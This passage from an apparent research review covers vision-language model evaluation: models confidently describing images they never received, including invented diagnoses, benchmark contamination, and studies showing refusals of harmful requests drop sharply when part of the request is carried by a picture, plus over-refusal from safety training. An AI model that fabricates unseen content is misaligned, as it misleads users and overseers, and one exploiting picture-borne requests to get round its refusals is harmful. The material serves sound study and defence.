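All four named fewer absent objects but also fewer real ones, though their captions stayed long. To measure how much of the improvement came from saying less, Lee made the original LLaVA-1.5 end its captions earlier. Lee did this by raising the score of the marker that a language model chooses to end its text, until the original model had the same recall as each trained one. On two sets of photographs, this alone reproduced 58% to 86% of the improvement in CHAIRi for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR. HA-DPO had improved too little for a reliable figure.

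The preference training did help, since RLAIF-V still had a CHAIRi about four points lower than the original model at equal recall. But none of the four had a significantly better F1 score, which counts both invented and missing objects. The missing objects were also hard to recover. When Lee made RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR write longer captions, about 95% of the added mentions repeated objects they had already named. The study covers one base model and one prompt, and it didn't test the models from Yu and colleagues or Nam and Jeong, so it doesn't show how much of their improvement has the same explanation. Reporting coverage alongside hallucination, as the study recommends, is easy and would answer that question.

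CHAIR-DPO is the clearest example of the danger because its training reward was based on CHAIR. Training on CHAIR encouraged models to leave out objects that are in the picture, whereas training on CIDEr had encouraged them to add plausible objects.

### Visual errors in the newest models

The models in these studies are years behind today's best, which make far fewer mistakes but still make most of them on images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. Of the questions, 316 have images and 228 are text only, and all are arranged in groups of four close variants. People answered 90.8% correctly in a test of one question from each group, mostly within a minute or two.

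The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four variants in a group four times, which averaged 86% for the same five models. If a model had a 97% chance of being right on each try and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The 86% figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions, some of which a model gets wrong every time.

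An AI judge attributed 73% of the 18 models' wrong answers to errors in visual perception, and a second judge from another company attributed 72%. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). CHAIR and POPE would miss both because they check only whether a type of object is present, so a caption that describes three mugs on a table where there are four has a CHAIRi of zero.

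On the stricter measure, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on groups of text questions and 64% to 89% on groups with images. The exact size of this gap depends on how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only those that at least one of several earlier models had failed, and most of the pictures came from an image generator, so the results don't show how often models misread ordinary photographs. But unfamiliar or badly drawn pictures probably don't explain the whole gap, because the visual questions in the initial pool were the hardest category for the models and the easiest for people.

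Giving a model more time to reason helps greatly with text, but it did little for images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on the stricter measure from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for visual ones.

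## MIRAGE: passing image tests without images

Accuracy alone can't show whether a vision-language model used an image, so researchers also run blind tests, which ask the same questions without the images and count how many the model still gets right. In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University published *Mirage*, which reported blind tests of leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that the models kept most of their accuracy and usually described the missing images as though they had received them.

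### Confident descriptions of missing images

The researchers wrote 200 questions that need an image, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models with no image attached. The questions cover 20 subjects, including birds, circuit diagrams and brain scans. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A reply that did neither counted as a mirage.

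On average, the models produced mirages over 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The rate depends heavily on the prompt. Testers often tell a model to base its statements on the visual evidence, because this improves accuracy when there is an image. With this instruction, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat apps pointed out missing images more often than the programming interfaces the researchers had used, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to a message removed this advantage. The risk of a mirage is therefore lower than 60% for someone who forgets to attach a photo in an app. The danger is greater in automated systems, where software writes the prompt and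 passes the reply to another program, so nobody may notice that an upload failed.

Later tests found similar behaviour. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) measured mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models on 19,004 samples. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models, most of them newer, on 1,116 questions about laboratory results. Without the images, only 9.2% of replies cited the missing image and withheld an answer. The rate was 48.0% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 15.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It was 3.0% for Claude Opus 5.5, but that model refused 500 of the questions even with images, and refusals for other reasons don't count towards the rate. Not all the remaining replies were mirages, because the prompt asked for an answer and a guess with a caveat counted as an answer.

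### Diagnoses from missing scans

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe five kinds of medical image and give a final diagnosis for each: a skin mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They repeated each request 200 times. They told the model that the message had one attachment, but they attached nothing.

"Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but the invented diseases together outnumbered them. These included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The experiment covers one model and a prompt that falsely claimed an attachment, so we can't infer from it how often patients would get such a diagnosis. It does show that the errors lean towards serious illness. One possible reason is that people tend to publish medical images that show something noteworthy, which would make disease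 more common in the training data than among patients.

An invented all-clear may be more dangerous than a false alarm because it might end the investigation, while a false alarm would usually lead to another test that could expose the mistake. GPT-5, for example, wrote a full report on a chest X-ray it had not been given and concluded that there was no acute abnormality.

### Six benchmarks without their images

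The researchers then ran four models on six widely used benchmarks, with and without the images. Three benchmarks cover medicine and microscopy, and three cover academic subjects and video. The researchers used the same prompts in both runs. For most benchmarks, the prompts included instructions to answer from the image or video and to select exactly one option.

Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The researchers call this proportion the mirage score:

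mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

MicroVQA, for example, has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of them (43.8%) correctly without the images. With the images, it answered 61.5% correctly, so its mirage score is 43.8 / 61.5, or about 0.71.

Models can get such questions right without the image in several ways. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (DatologyAI Team, 2026) gives examples from other benchmarks. A model may know that a mosquito develops in four stages, or guess that a toilet is white because most toilets are. It can also work out how often the digit 2 appears in the numbers from 1 to 30, since that question doesn't depend on a picture. Models may also have encountered the benchmark during training. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that the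 model had learned something about how that benchmark's questions and answers are written.

Removing such questions once isn't enough. MMMU-Pro, one of the six benchmarks, was built by filtering out questions that text-only models could answer. GPT-5.1 still answered 829 of its 1,730 questions correctly without images, or 48%, while random guessing among four options would give 25%.

### Subtracting lucky guesses

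Lucky guesses raise the mirage score, even though they aren't evidence that the text gave the answer away. MicroVQA's questions have five options, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy. If GPT-5.1 had guessed at random whenever it lacked an image, its mirage score would still have been 20 / 61.5, or 0.33. The problem is worse for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark with yes-or-no questions, where a model with 75% accuracy that guessed at random without images would have a mirage score of 0.67. This may partly explain why Asadi and colleagues found the highest scores on medical benchmarks.

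Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract chance from both accuracies:

corrected score = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

For GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, this is (43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20), or 0.57. The table shows the values from both formulas for the Stanford results on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark whose questions also have five options.

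| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

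The correction can also change how benchmarks compare. For a small Qwen model, Ye and colleagues found nearly identical uncorrected scores on BLINK (0.83) and MathVerse (0.85). After the correction, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.66, so BLINK depends on its images far more than MathVerse does.

Gemini 3 Pro's results contradict one of Asadi and colleagues' main claims, that accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy from images for every model and benchmark. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro got 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it got 37.9% and gained 39.9 points. Its blind accuracy may be lower because it relies more on images or because it more often declined to answer without them, and a blind score can't distinguish between these explanations. The broader finding still holds for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro after the correction, since each kept more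 than half of its above-chance accuracy on both benchmarks.

### Lower scores when told to guess

In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to take its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy fell in 23 of the 30 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

Asadi and colleagues conclude that when a model treats a missing image as present, it draws on patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when it knowingly guesses. This is possible, but they tested only one model, and the added instruction also asked it to write down its reasons. Benchmark makers often tell a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need an image. Even if Asadi and colleagues' explanation is wrong, this method can miss questions that the model would answer correctly under the normal prompt.

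### A text-only model that beat radiologists

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on ReXVQA, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They used 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions and answers, without the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, the model outscored all the leading multimodal models in the comparison. It also beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

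Because the model can't read X-rays, this is a finding about the benchmark. Alibaba released the model about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so it probably hadn't already learned the answers. It must have used regularities in the wording of the questions and options. Training on 100,000 similar questions gave it an advantage that radiologists would not have had and that would be useless with a real patient. But developers often train medical models on a benchmark's public questions, and they could easily mistake the same kind of improvement for skill at reading scans.

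### B-Clean and its selection effect

The researchers propose B-Clean, a procedure for making existing benchmarks fairer. It first runs every model without images and removes each question that at least one of them answered correctly. It then compares the models on the remaining questions with images. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed about three quarters of each benchmark. MicroVQA shrank from 1,042 questions to 240.

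GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The score is so low because B-Clean leaves only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image. If the model ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers, it would score 0%. The 15.4% therefore doesn't measure how well GPT-5.1 interprets images, and Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute.

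B-Clean also discards much of the evidence that a model uses images. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images, but B-Clean kept only 37 of those and removed the other 604. Of all the questions B-Clean removed, GPT-5.1 had answered 456 correctly without images, so it got at least 148 of the 604 right only with the image. B-Clean removed those because another model had answered them correctly without images.

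Some of those blind answers were probably luck. The DatologyAI Team gives the probability that at least one of M random guessers picks the right option out of N:

1 − (1 − 1/N)^M

If three models guess at random on a five-option question, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. B-Clean would therefore remove about half of a five-option benchmark even if every question required its image. Comparing more models would leave fewer questions.

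Questions with wrong answer keys can survive the cleaning, because models tend to miss them with or without the image. If 50 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions had a wrong key and 40 of them survived, their share of the test would rise from 5% to 17%.

The order of the models changed on two of the three cleaned benchmarks. The researchers take this as a sign that blind answers had inflated the original rankings. But the new gaps are small. Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro by about five questions out of 428, and GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM by about ten out of 514.

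### How many questions need their image

Researchers had already found in 2024 that models could answer many questions in popular image tests without the images, so they built MMStar, a benchmark that leaves such questions out. Two larger audits followed in 2026, and their results depend heavily on what they count as answerable without the images.

To build a cleaned collection called DatBench, the DatologyAI Team ran 27 small models on 33 datasets without the images. It usually discarded an open-ended question if even one model answered it correctly, but set a higher threshold for multiple choice to allow for guessing. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had five models each answer 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks eight times, and removed a question only if the average accuracy was high.

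| Method | A question counts as answerable without its image if… | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| B-Clean | any of 3 models gets it right | 74% to 77% |
| DatBench | any of 27 models gets it right (more for multiple choice) | 72% of general questions |
| MMGist | average accuracy exceeds 50% (80% for yes-or-no questions) | 40.7% |

MMGist's rule is the most informative of the three because a few lucky guesses aren't enough to remove a question, yet it still removed two in five questions. On AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, the models averaged 66.7% accuracy without the diagrams.

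These questions inflate scores more than they distort rankings. After Yuan and colleagues removed them, along with questions that were too easy or had faulty answers, the average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.98. The correlation is high partly because the models differ so much in ability that almost any set of questions would rank them similarly. The exact order can still matter to someone choosing between similar models. GPT-5, for example, fell from fifth to eighth.

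### Tests that depend on their images

Test designers can write questions that are hard to answer without seeing the images or videos. *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, by Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), has 522 questions about images and videos. One question is whether a car would fit between two parked ones, and another is why a person stops chasing a bus. Models answer in their own words, and another model grades the answers against a list of required points.

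GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, giving a mirage score of 0.12. It answered only four of the 522 questions correctly in all three attempts without them. Most of its correct answers without them were on questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and invented supporting details. Much of the difference from MicroVQA probably comes from the free-form answers, which give a model no options to compare or guess among. When the DatologyAI Team removed the options from AI2D, average accuracy with the diagrams fell from 77.6% to 40.5%.

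A low score without the images isn't enough to show that a test is sound, because wrong answer keys also lower scores. People scored 93.1% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, which is good evidence that its questions are answerable. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write questions about 540 images. Six small open models scored 1% to 9% without the images, but human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers in the hardest set, which Gemini had written from the images alone.

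Checking questions once before release may not be enough either. Han and colleagues removed or revised the laboratory questions that could be answered from text alone, but the 28 models they tested still averaged 21.0% without images, compared with 35.5% with images. Some of the 21.0% will have come from correct guesses on multiple-choice questions.

### Training without images

The same weakness affects training. Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on geometry problems by rewarding correct answers. They trained one version with the diagrams and another with only the questions, then tested both with the diagrams. Before this training, the model got 17.5% right. Training with diagrams added 23.8 points, and training without them added 13.7, or 57% of the full gain. Training with plain grey rectangles in place of the diagrams produced 52% of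 the full gain. For a 7-billion-parameter model, grey rectangles produced 78% of the gain from diagrams.

The trained models still needed the diagrams at test time, and no version gained more than 5 points without them. A blind test would therefore suggest that the improvement was visual, even though training without diagrams could have produced over half of it. The models had presumably become better at reasoning about what they could already see. To find out whether training improved a model's vision, a developer also has to run the training without images.

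Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training does so little to discourage a model from ignoring images. Training lowers a model's average loss, which measures how little probability it gives to the correct answers. A perfect model that uses the image can improve on a perfect text-only model by at most

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer A, given either the question Q alone or both Q and the image V. If half of all toilets were white and half were pink, the image would remove one bit of uncertainty about the colour. If 90% were white, it would remove only 0.47 bits, so training would push the model less towards using the image. Ordinary training data also has no examples with missing or mismatched images, so the model doesn't learn how to respond to them.

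Both problems call for new data. Ye and colleagues generated plots of labelled points and asked questions such as "What is the x-coordinate of the lowest point?" Each question came with two versions of the plot, and in about two thirds of these pairs the answers differed, so a model couldn't learn to answer from the text alone. After training on plots of 8 and 12 points, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on plots of 20 points rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on grey rectangles instead produced almost none of this improvement.

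To reduce mirages, Ahmed and colleagues paired each training question with its own image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image, and trained the model to decline in the last three cases. In an earlier stage, they trained the connector to match questions with the right images. Across ten open models, the mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Training on examples of refusals alone did not have this effect, so the models needed the mismatched images to learn when to decline.

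Blank images no longer produced mirages. Most of the remaining mirages came from wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. The tradeoff was over-refusal. In four training runs of one model, it wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of questions that came with the correct image, enough variation to affect whether a product would be useful.

### What an image benchmark should report

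A benchmark should report at least three numbers: accuracy with images, accuracy without them and the accuracy expected from guessing. For GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, these are 61.5%, 43.8% and 20%. The test without images should use the same prompt as the normal one, since telling a model to guess can hide some of the problem. It should also cover every model in the comparison, because a question that one model can't answer without the image may be easy for another.

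The report should separate wrong answers from replies that point out the missing image. A blind accuracy score counts both as failures, although pointing out the missing image is the right response. The report should also give human accuracy with the images, to show that the questions have correct answers. If the test's makers used models' responses to filter the questions, they should name those models and the filtering rule so that readers can judge how the selection affects the scores.

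Blind accuracy doesn't show whether a model reads the details of an image or only reacts to having one. Pairs of images can test this. Ye and colleagues asked the same question about two plots that differed in one fact, which changed the correct answer. They gave credit only if the model got both right. A model that ignores the images gives the same answer twice and scores zero, however well it knows the subject.

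## Refusals that weaken when a picture is added

Safety researchers compare how often a model refuses the same harmful requests in text alone and with a picture. In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found large differences between the two rates in all six models they tested.

One study used 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, a public collection with two versions of each request. The second version uses a picture to convey part of the meaning.

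| Model | Refused, text only | Refused, with picture | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.6% | 0.6% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 49.8% | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% | 26.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% | 22.1 |

The first four are open models, whose average refusal rate fell from 57.5% to 25.9%, or about 32 points.

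### Whether both versions ask for the same thing

The lower refusal rates might be reasonable if the pictures only made the requests vaguer. MMAligner ran two checks to test this. In the first, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash compared the text-only and picture versions of each harmful request and judged that 97% and 98% of the pairs, respectively, had the same intent. But both models received only the text of the picture version. They couldn't assess what the picture added, so this check is weak evidence that the intent stayed the same.

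The second check is more convincing. GPT-5.4-mini compared the original written requests with the answers that the four open models had given instead of refusing. On average, 61% of the answers fully met the request, 31% partly met it and 7% were off topic, so the models had mostly interpreted the requests correctly. The harm varied between models, though, since only 25% of LLaVA-NeXT's answers were complete.

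A 2025 study by Qu, Backes and Zhang also tested recognition and judgement separately. Their dataset, UnsafeConcepts, has about 1,500 images of 75 harmful concepts. Most of the eight models they tested could identify the concepts but sometimes judged them safe. The open models were consistently worse at judging the same concepts in images than in words.

The size of the gap in *MMAligner* is uncertain. In a later experiment on 772 of the 972 requests, the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 refused 25.4% of the picture versions, or about 196. In the first experiment it had refused six of the 972, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With the later figures, the four open models refuse 38.1% on average, which would reduce the gap from 32 points to about 19 if the text results stayed the same.

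### Results for newer models

The gap has affected commercial products, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Both are small, inexpensive models from generations their developers have since replaced, and the team tested no flagship model. The results therefore don't show whether today's best commercial models have the gap.

Several recent open models refuse harmful requests about as often with a picture as without one when the text still contains the whole request. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 472 harmful requests, first alone and then with various pictures. Five models refused more than 90% in every condition. Gemma 4 31B refused 94.5% without a picture and 99.5% with a harmful one. Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate fell from 90.7% to 76.9%, less than half its fall in *MMAligner*, where the picture replaced some of the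 words.

Models were less consistent when the question was neutral and all the harmful content was in the picture. Refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% for pictures that showed the harmful activity and from 62% to 100% for pictures that named it in writing. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the time with the first kind of picture and 89.2% with the second. Refusals seem to depend heavily on words, even when the model has to read them from a picture.

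### The internal-shift account

The leading explanation is that a picture moves the model's internal state away from the region where text training taught it to refuse. Just before a model starts its answer, the vector at the last position of the input summarises what it has read. Researchers collect these vectors for harmful written requests that the model refuses and for harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other:

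d = average(refused harmful text) − average(harmless text)

The result is a direction in the model's internal space that leads from answering towards refusing. The position of a new input x along this direction is

s(x) = (e(x) − m) · d / |d|

where e(x) is the input's vector and m is the average vector for harmless inputs. The model tends to refuse when s(x) is above some threshold, τ. Safety training on text puts most harmful written requests above τ. A picture adds hundreds of vectors of a kind that this training never included, and they change e(x). If the change lowers s(x) enough, the request falls below the threshold and the model answers it.

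Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, reported such a shift and tried to reverse it. Without retraining, their method reduced LLaVA-7B's rate of unsafe answers to requests with pictures from 61.5% to as low as 3.2%.

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, examined which way a picture moves a model's internal state. They made a text version of each request by replacing the picture with a caption, which kept the meaning roughly the same. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless text requests using the internal vectors of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. It was about 90% accurate on text but only about 60% accurate on the picture versions. It labelled about 70% of the harmful picture requests safe, and these made up most of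 its errors. The more a picture moved a group of harmful requests towards the classifier's safe side, the more of them the model answered.

One of their results suggests that, in these two older models, pictures blurred the difference between harmful and harmless requests as well as shifting them. If pictures had moved all requests by the same amount, harmful and harmless ones would have stayed as far apart as before, and a new classifier trained on picture requests should also have reached about 90%, but it reached only about 65%.

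Correlations can't show that position along the direction causes refusals, so the MMAligner team changed that position directly. When they moved the internal vectors by τ towards refusal on 50 harmless requests with pictures, the four open models refused 68% to 92% of the requests. The models refused 0% to 8% when the team moved the vectors the same distance the opposite way, and 0% to 18% when it moved them at a right angle. The direction learned from text therefore still controls refusals when there is a picture, but the threshold carries over less well, and the team had to measure it again for requests with pictures.

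Li, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by looking for individual neurons that cause refusals. Using harmful text, they found an average of 88 per model, less than 0.01% of the model's neurons. Holding these neurons at their usual values for harmless requests lowered refusals of harmful text by 9 to 33 points, and also lowered refusals when pictures were included. The same search with harmful pictures found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling them had no consistent effect. Text training evidently provides most of the refusal mechanism for both kinds of input.

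### Pictures that make models stricter

Adding a picture can weaken a model's refusals or strengthen them. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, which gave 22 settings. The image clearly changed the refusal threshold in 17 of the 22, making ten stricter and seven looser. The ten stricter settings suggest that pictures don't always move requests towards the safe side, since that would weaken refusals.

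| Model | Harmless refused: text → blank image | Harmful refused: text → blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% → 74.1% | 90.1% → 96.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 50.3% → 77.6% | 96.9% → 98.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 50.8% → 27.8% | 97.5% → 93.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 "Clean" | 20.9% → 4.8% | 61.8% → 29.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 "Mixed" | 56.8% → 71.9% | 87.2% → 95.4% |

Harmless requests are essential to this test. A fall in refusals of harmful requests could mean that the model has become worse at recognising harm or that it has become more reluctant to refuse anything. Signal detection theory separates the two. If H is the refusal rate on harmful requests and F the rate on harmless ones, then

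separation = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For LLaVA-1.5 "Clean", the blank image barely changed the separation (1.11 to 1.12) but raised the threshold from 0.25 to 1.10. The model distinguished harmful from harmless requests as well as before but refused far fewer of both. In all 14 settings where both refusal rates clearly changed, they moved in the same direction.

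The content of the image mattered little. Ordinary photographs had about the same effect as the blank image in most settings, while neutral text of the same length usually did not.

These findings seem to contradict Li, Zhang and colleagues, who concluded that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". Zhang, Feng and colleagues call this incorrect. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of requests. Most models refuse nearly all blatantly harmful requests, so a moderate change in the refusal threshold has little visible effect on how often they refuse them. For Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct, the blank image raised refusals of harmful requests by less than 2 points but refusals of harmless ones by 27 points.

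The internal-shift account can also explain why some models become stricter when a picture is added, if pictures shift different models in different directions. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) found in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that both harmful and harmless pictures moved Gemma 3's internal state towards refusal. Developers therefore can't assume that pictures will make a model more permissive, and a test with only harmful requests would miss a rise in over-refusal.

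### Whether image training erodes safety

A rival explanation is that training on images and text overwrites some of the earlier safety training. Zong and colleagues, who published the safety dataset VLGuard in 2024, attributed the weaker refusals to forgetting during this training and to harmful examples in the data. Removing those examples may not be enough, since Lee, Kim and colleagues found that refusals weakened even with filtered data.

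*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compared three older vision-language models with the language models they came from. Across seven kinds of content, the rate at which the models avoided harmful answers to text never fell by more than 3 percentage points, which suggests that training had not simply erased their safety. With pictures, no model's rate exceeded 6% for any kind of content. For example, Qwen-VL-Chat avoided harmful answers to text about knives 88.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% for its language model, but its rate for pictures of knives was 5.4%.

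The test exaggerates the danger because the task was to describe the content, and some of the pictures showed alcohol and cigarettes, which are often harmless to describe. But it is good evidence that these models still refused harmful requests made in text.

Training could still cause the gap in another way. In ordinary image training, almost every picture comes with a helpful answer, so a model might learn to answer whenever there is a picture while still refusing harmful text. The blank-image results fit this possibility. The Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL-8B are the same size but had different later training, and the image moved their thresholds in opposite directions. The internal shift may be how a picture changes refusals, and the model's training may determine which way the shift goes.

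### Safety training with images

The most direct fix is to train the model on harmful requests that include pictures, paired with refusals. VLGuard, a dataset built for this, has 2,000 training examples, some harmful and some harmless. Its developers also released the two versions of LLaVA-1.5 in the table above. They removed harmful examples from the model's ordinary training data to make "Clean" and added the VLGuard examples to make "Mixed".

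With a blank image attached, "Mixed" refused 95.4% of harmful requests, compared with 29.3% for "Clean". It also refused 71.9% of harmless requests, compared with 4.8% for "Clean". The harmless requests were written to sound risky, so over-refusal would be lower in everyday use, but "Mixed" was clearly much more likely to refuse in general.

SPA-VL, also from 2024, is a much larger dataset, with about 100,000 questions about images, each paired with a better and a worse answer. Developers can therefore use preference methods such as DPO instead of training the model to copy refusals. Preference training can reward a helpful answer over an unnecessary refusal, but only if the dataset contains enough borderline cases. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) notes that these cases are expensive to label because the decision depends on details of both the picture and the text. It also reports that safety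 training supervised by a teacher model can make multimodal reasoning models refuse substantially more borderline requests.

Lee, Kim and colleagues proposed merging model weights instead. A developer trains one copy of the model for vision and another for safety, then combines their weights, for example by averaging each pair. The researchers found that the two kinds of training have conflicting objectives and that merging preserved helpfulness better than applying both to a single model. Merging needs no further training once both copies exist, but the developer still has to train the safety copy.

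### Correcting the shift

If the refusal mechanism still works, a developer may be able to correct the model's internal state while it is running. The method of Liu, Shang and colleagues, called CMRM, estimates how pictures change the internal vectors on average and subtracts a multiple of this change. ShiftDC, the method of Zou and colleagues, removes only the part of the change that affects safety. If c is the difference between a request's vector with the picture and its vector with a caption instead, and u is the direction from harmful to harmless text, then the corrected vector is

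e′ = e − (c · u / u · u) u

The rest of c stays in place because it contains what the model needs to know about the picture.

D'Incà and colleagues developed a third method, MARS, which needs no harmful images. It estimates the general effect of pictures from randomly coloured ones and subtracts it when judging whether a request is harmful. If the remaining vector points towards refusal, MARS pushes the model further in that direction. The researchers asked five models to caption harmful and harmless images and measured usefulness with MMMU, a test of academic questions about images.

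| Model | Harmful images refused | Harmless images refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

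Written examples of harm alone were enough to raise refusals of harmful images in every model. Without the correction for the general effect of pictures, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the harmless images. The side effects were small for four models but severe for Qwen3.5, which lost a quarter of its accuracy on MMMU, though it refused hardly any harmless images in the captioning test. Testing over-refusal on one task can therefore miss a serious loss of accuracy on another.

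The MMAligner team chose to retrain the model lightly, using 200 pairs of requests. For a harmful request with a picture, let δ = s(x) − τ, its distance beyond the refusal threshold. Training minimises

loss = 0.5 log(1 + e^(−δ)) + 0.05 max(0, δ)²

The first term pushes the request past the threshold, and the second limits how far past it the request goes. A separate loss keeps the vectors of harmless requests close to their original values. Overshooting the threshold harms general image understanding. Halving the weight of the second term lowered the average score on MMBench, a general test of that ability, from 70.7 to 63.8.

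After this training, the four open models refused an average of 99.8% of harmful requests with pictures, and their MMBench scores fell by about 1.1%. With ordinary training on the same number of safety examples, they refused 67.3%. In the team's tests, the refusal rate was 62.1% with CMRM and 63.0% with ShiftDC, and both methods reduced MMBench scores by more than 20%. These figures may understate how well the two methods work, because the team tested its own versions at a fixed strength, and its version of ShiftDC applied the same general correction to every request.

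The 99.8% is also a best case, since the training and test requests came from the same collection. On SaLAD, a separate set of everyday dangers, the average refusal rate rose from 23.8% to 75.0%. The trained models refused at most 3.3% of ordinary harmless requests, but the team didn't test harmless requests that sound risky, the kind that had revealed the VLGuard model's over-refusal.

Methods that reactivate text refusals can't add refusals the text model never learned. They can do little about joint harm, where neither the words nor the picture is harmful alone. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o's refusals carried over well to speech, so these results for pictures may not apply there.

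### Harmful training that text tests understate

Safety can also weaken when someone adapts a finished model to a new task. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 pictures of faces paired with questions and racially stereotyped answers. They then tested it on unrelated questions, of which 150 were text-only and 250 were about everyday photographs. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for misaligned behaviour, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question.

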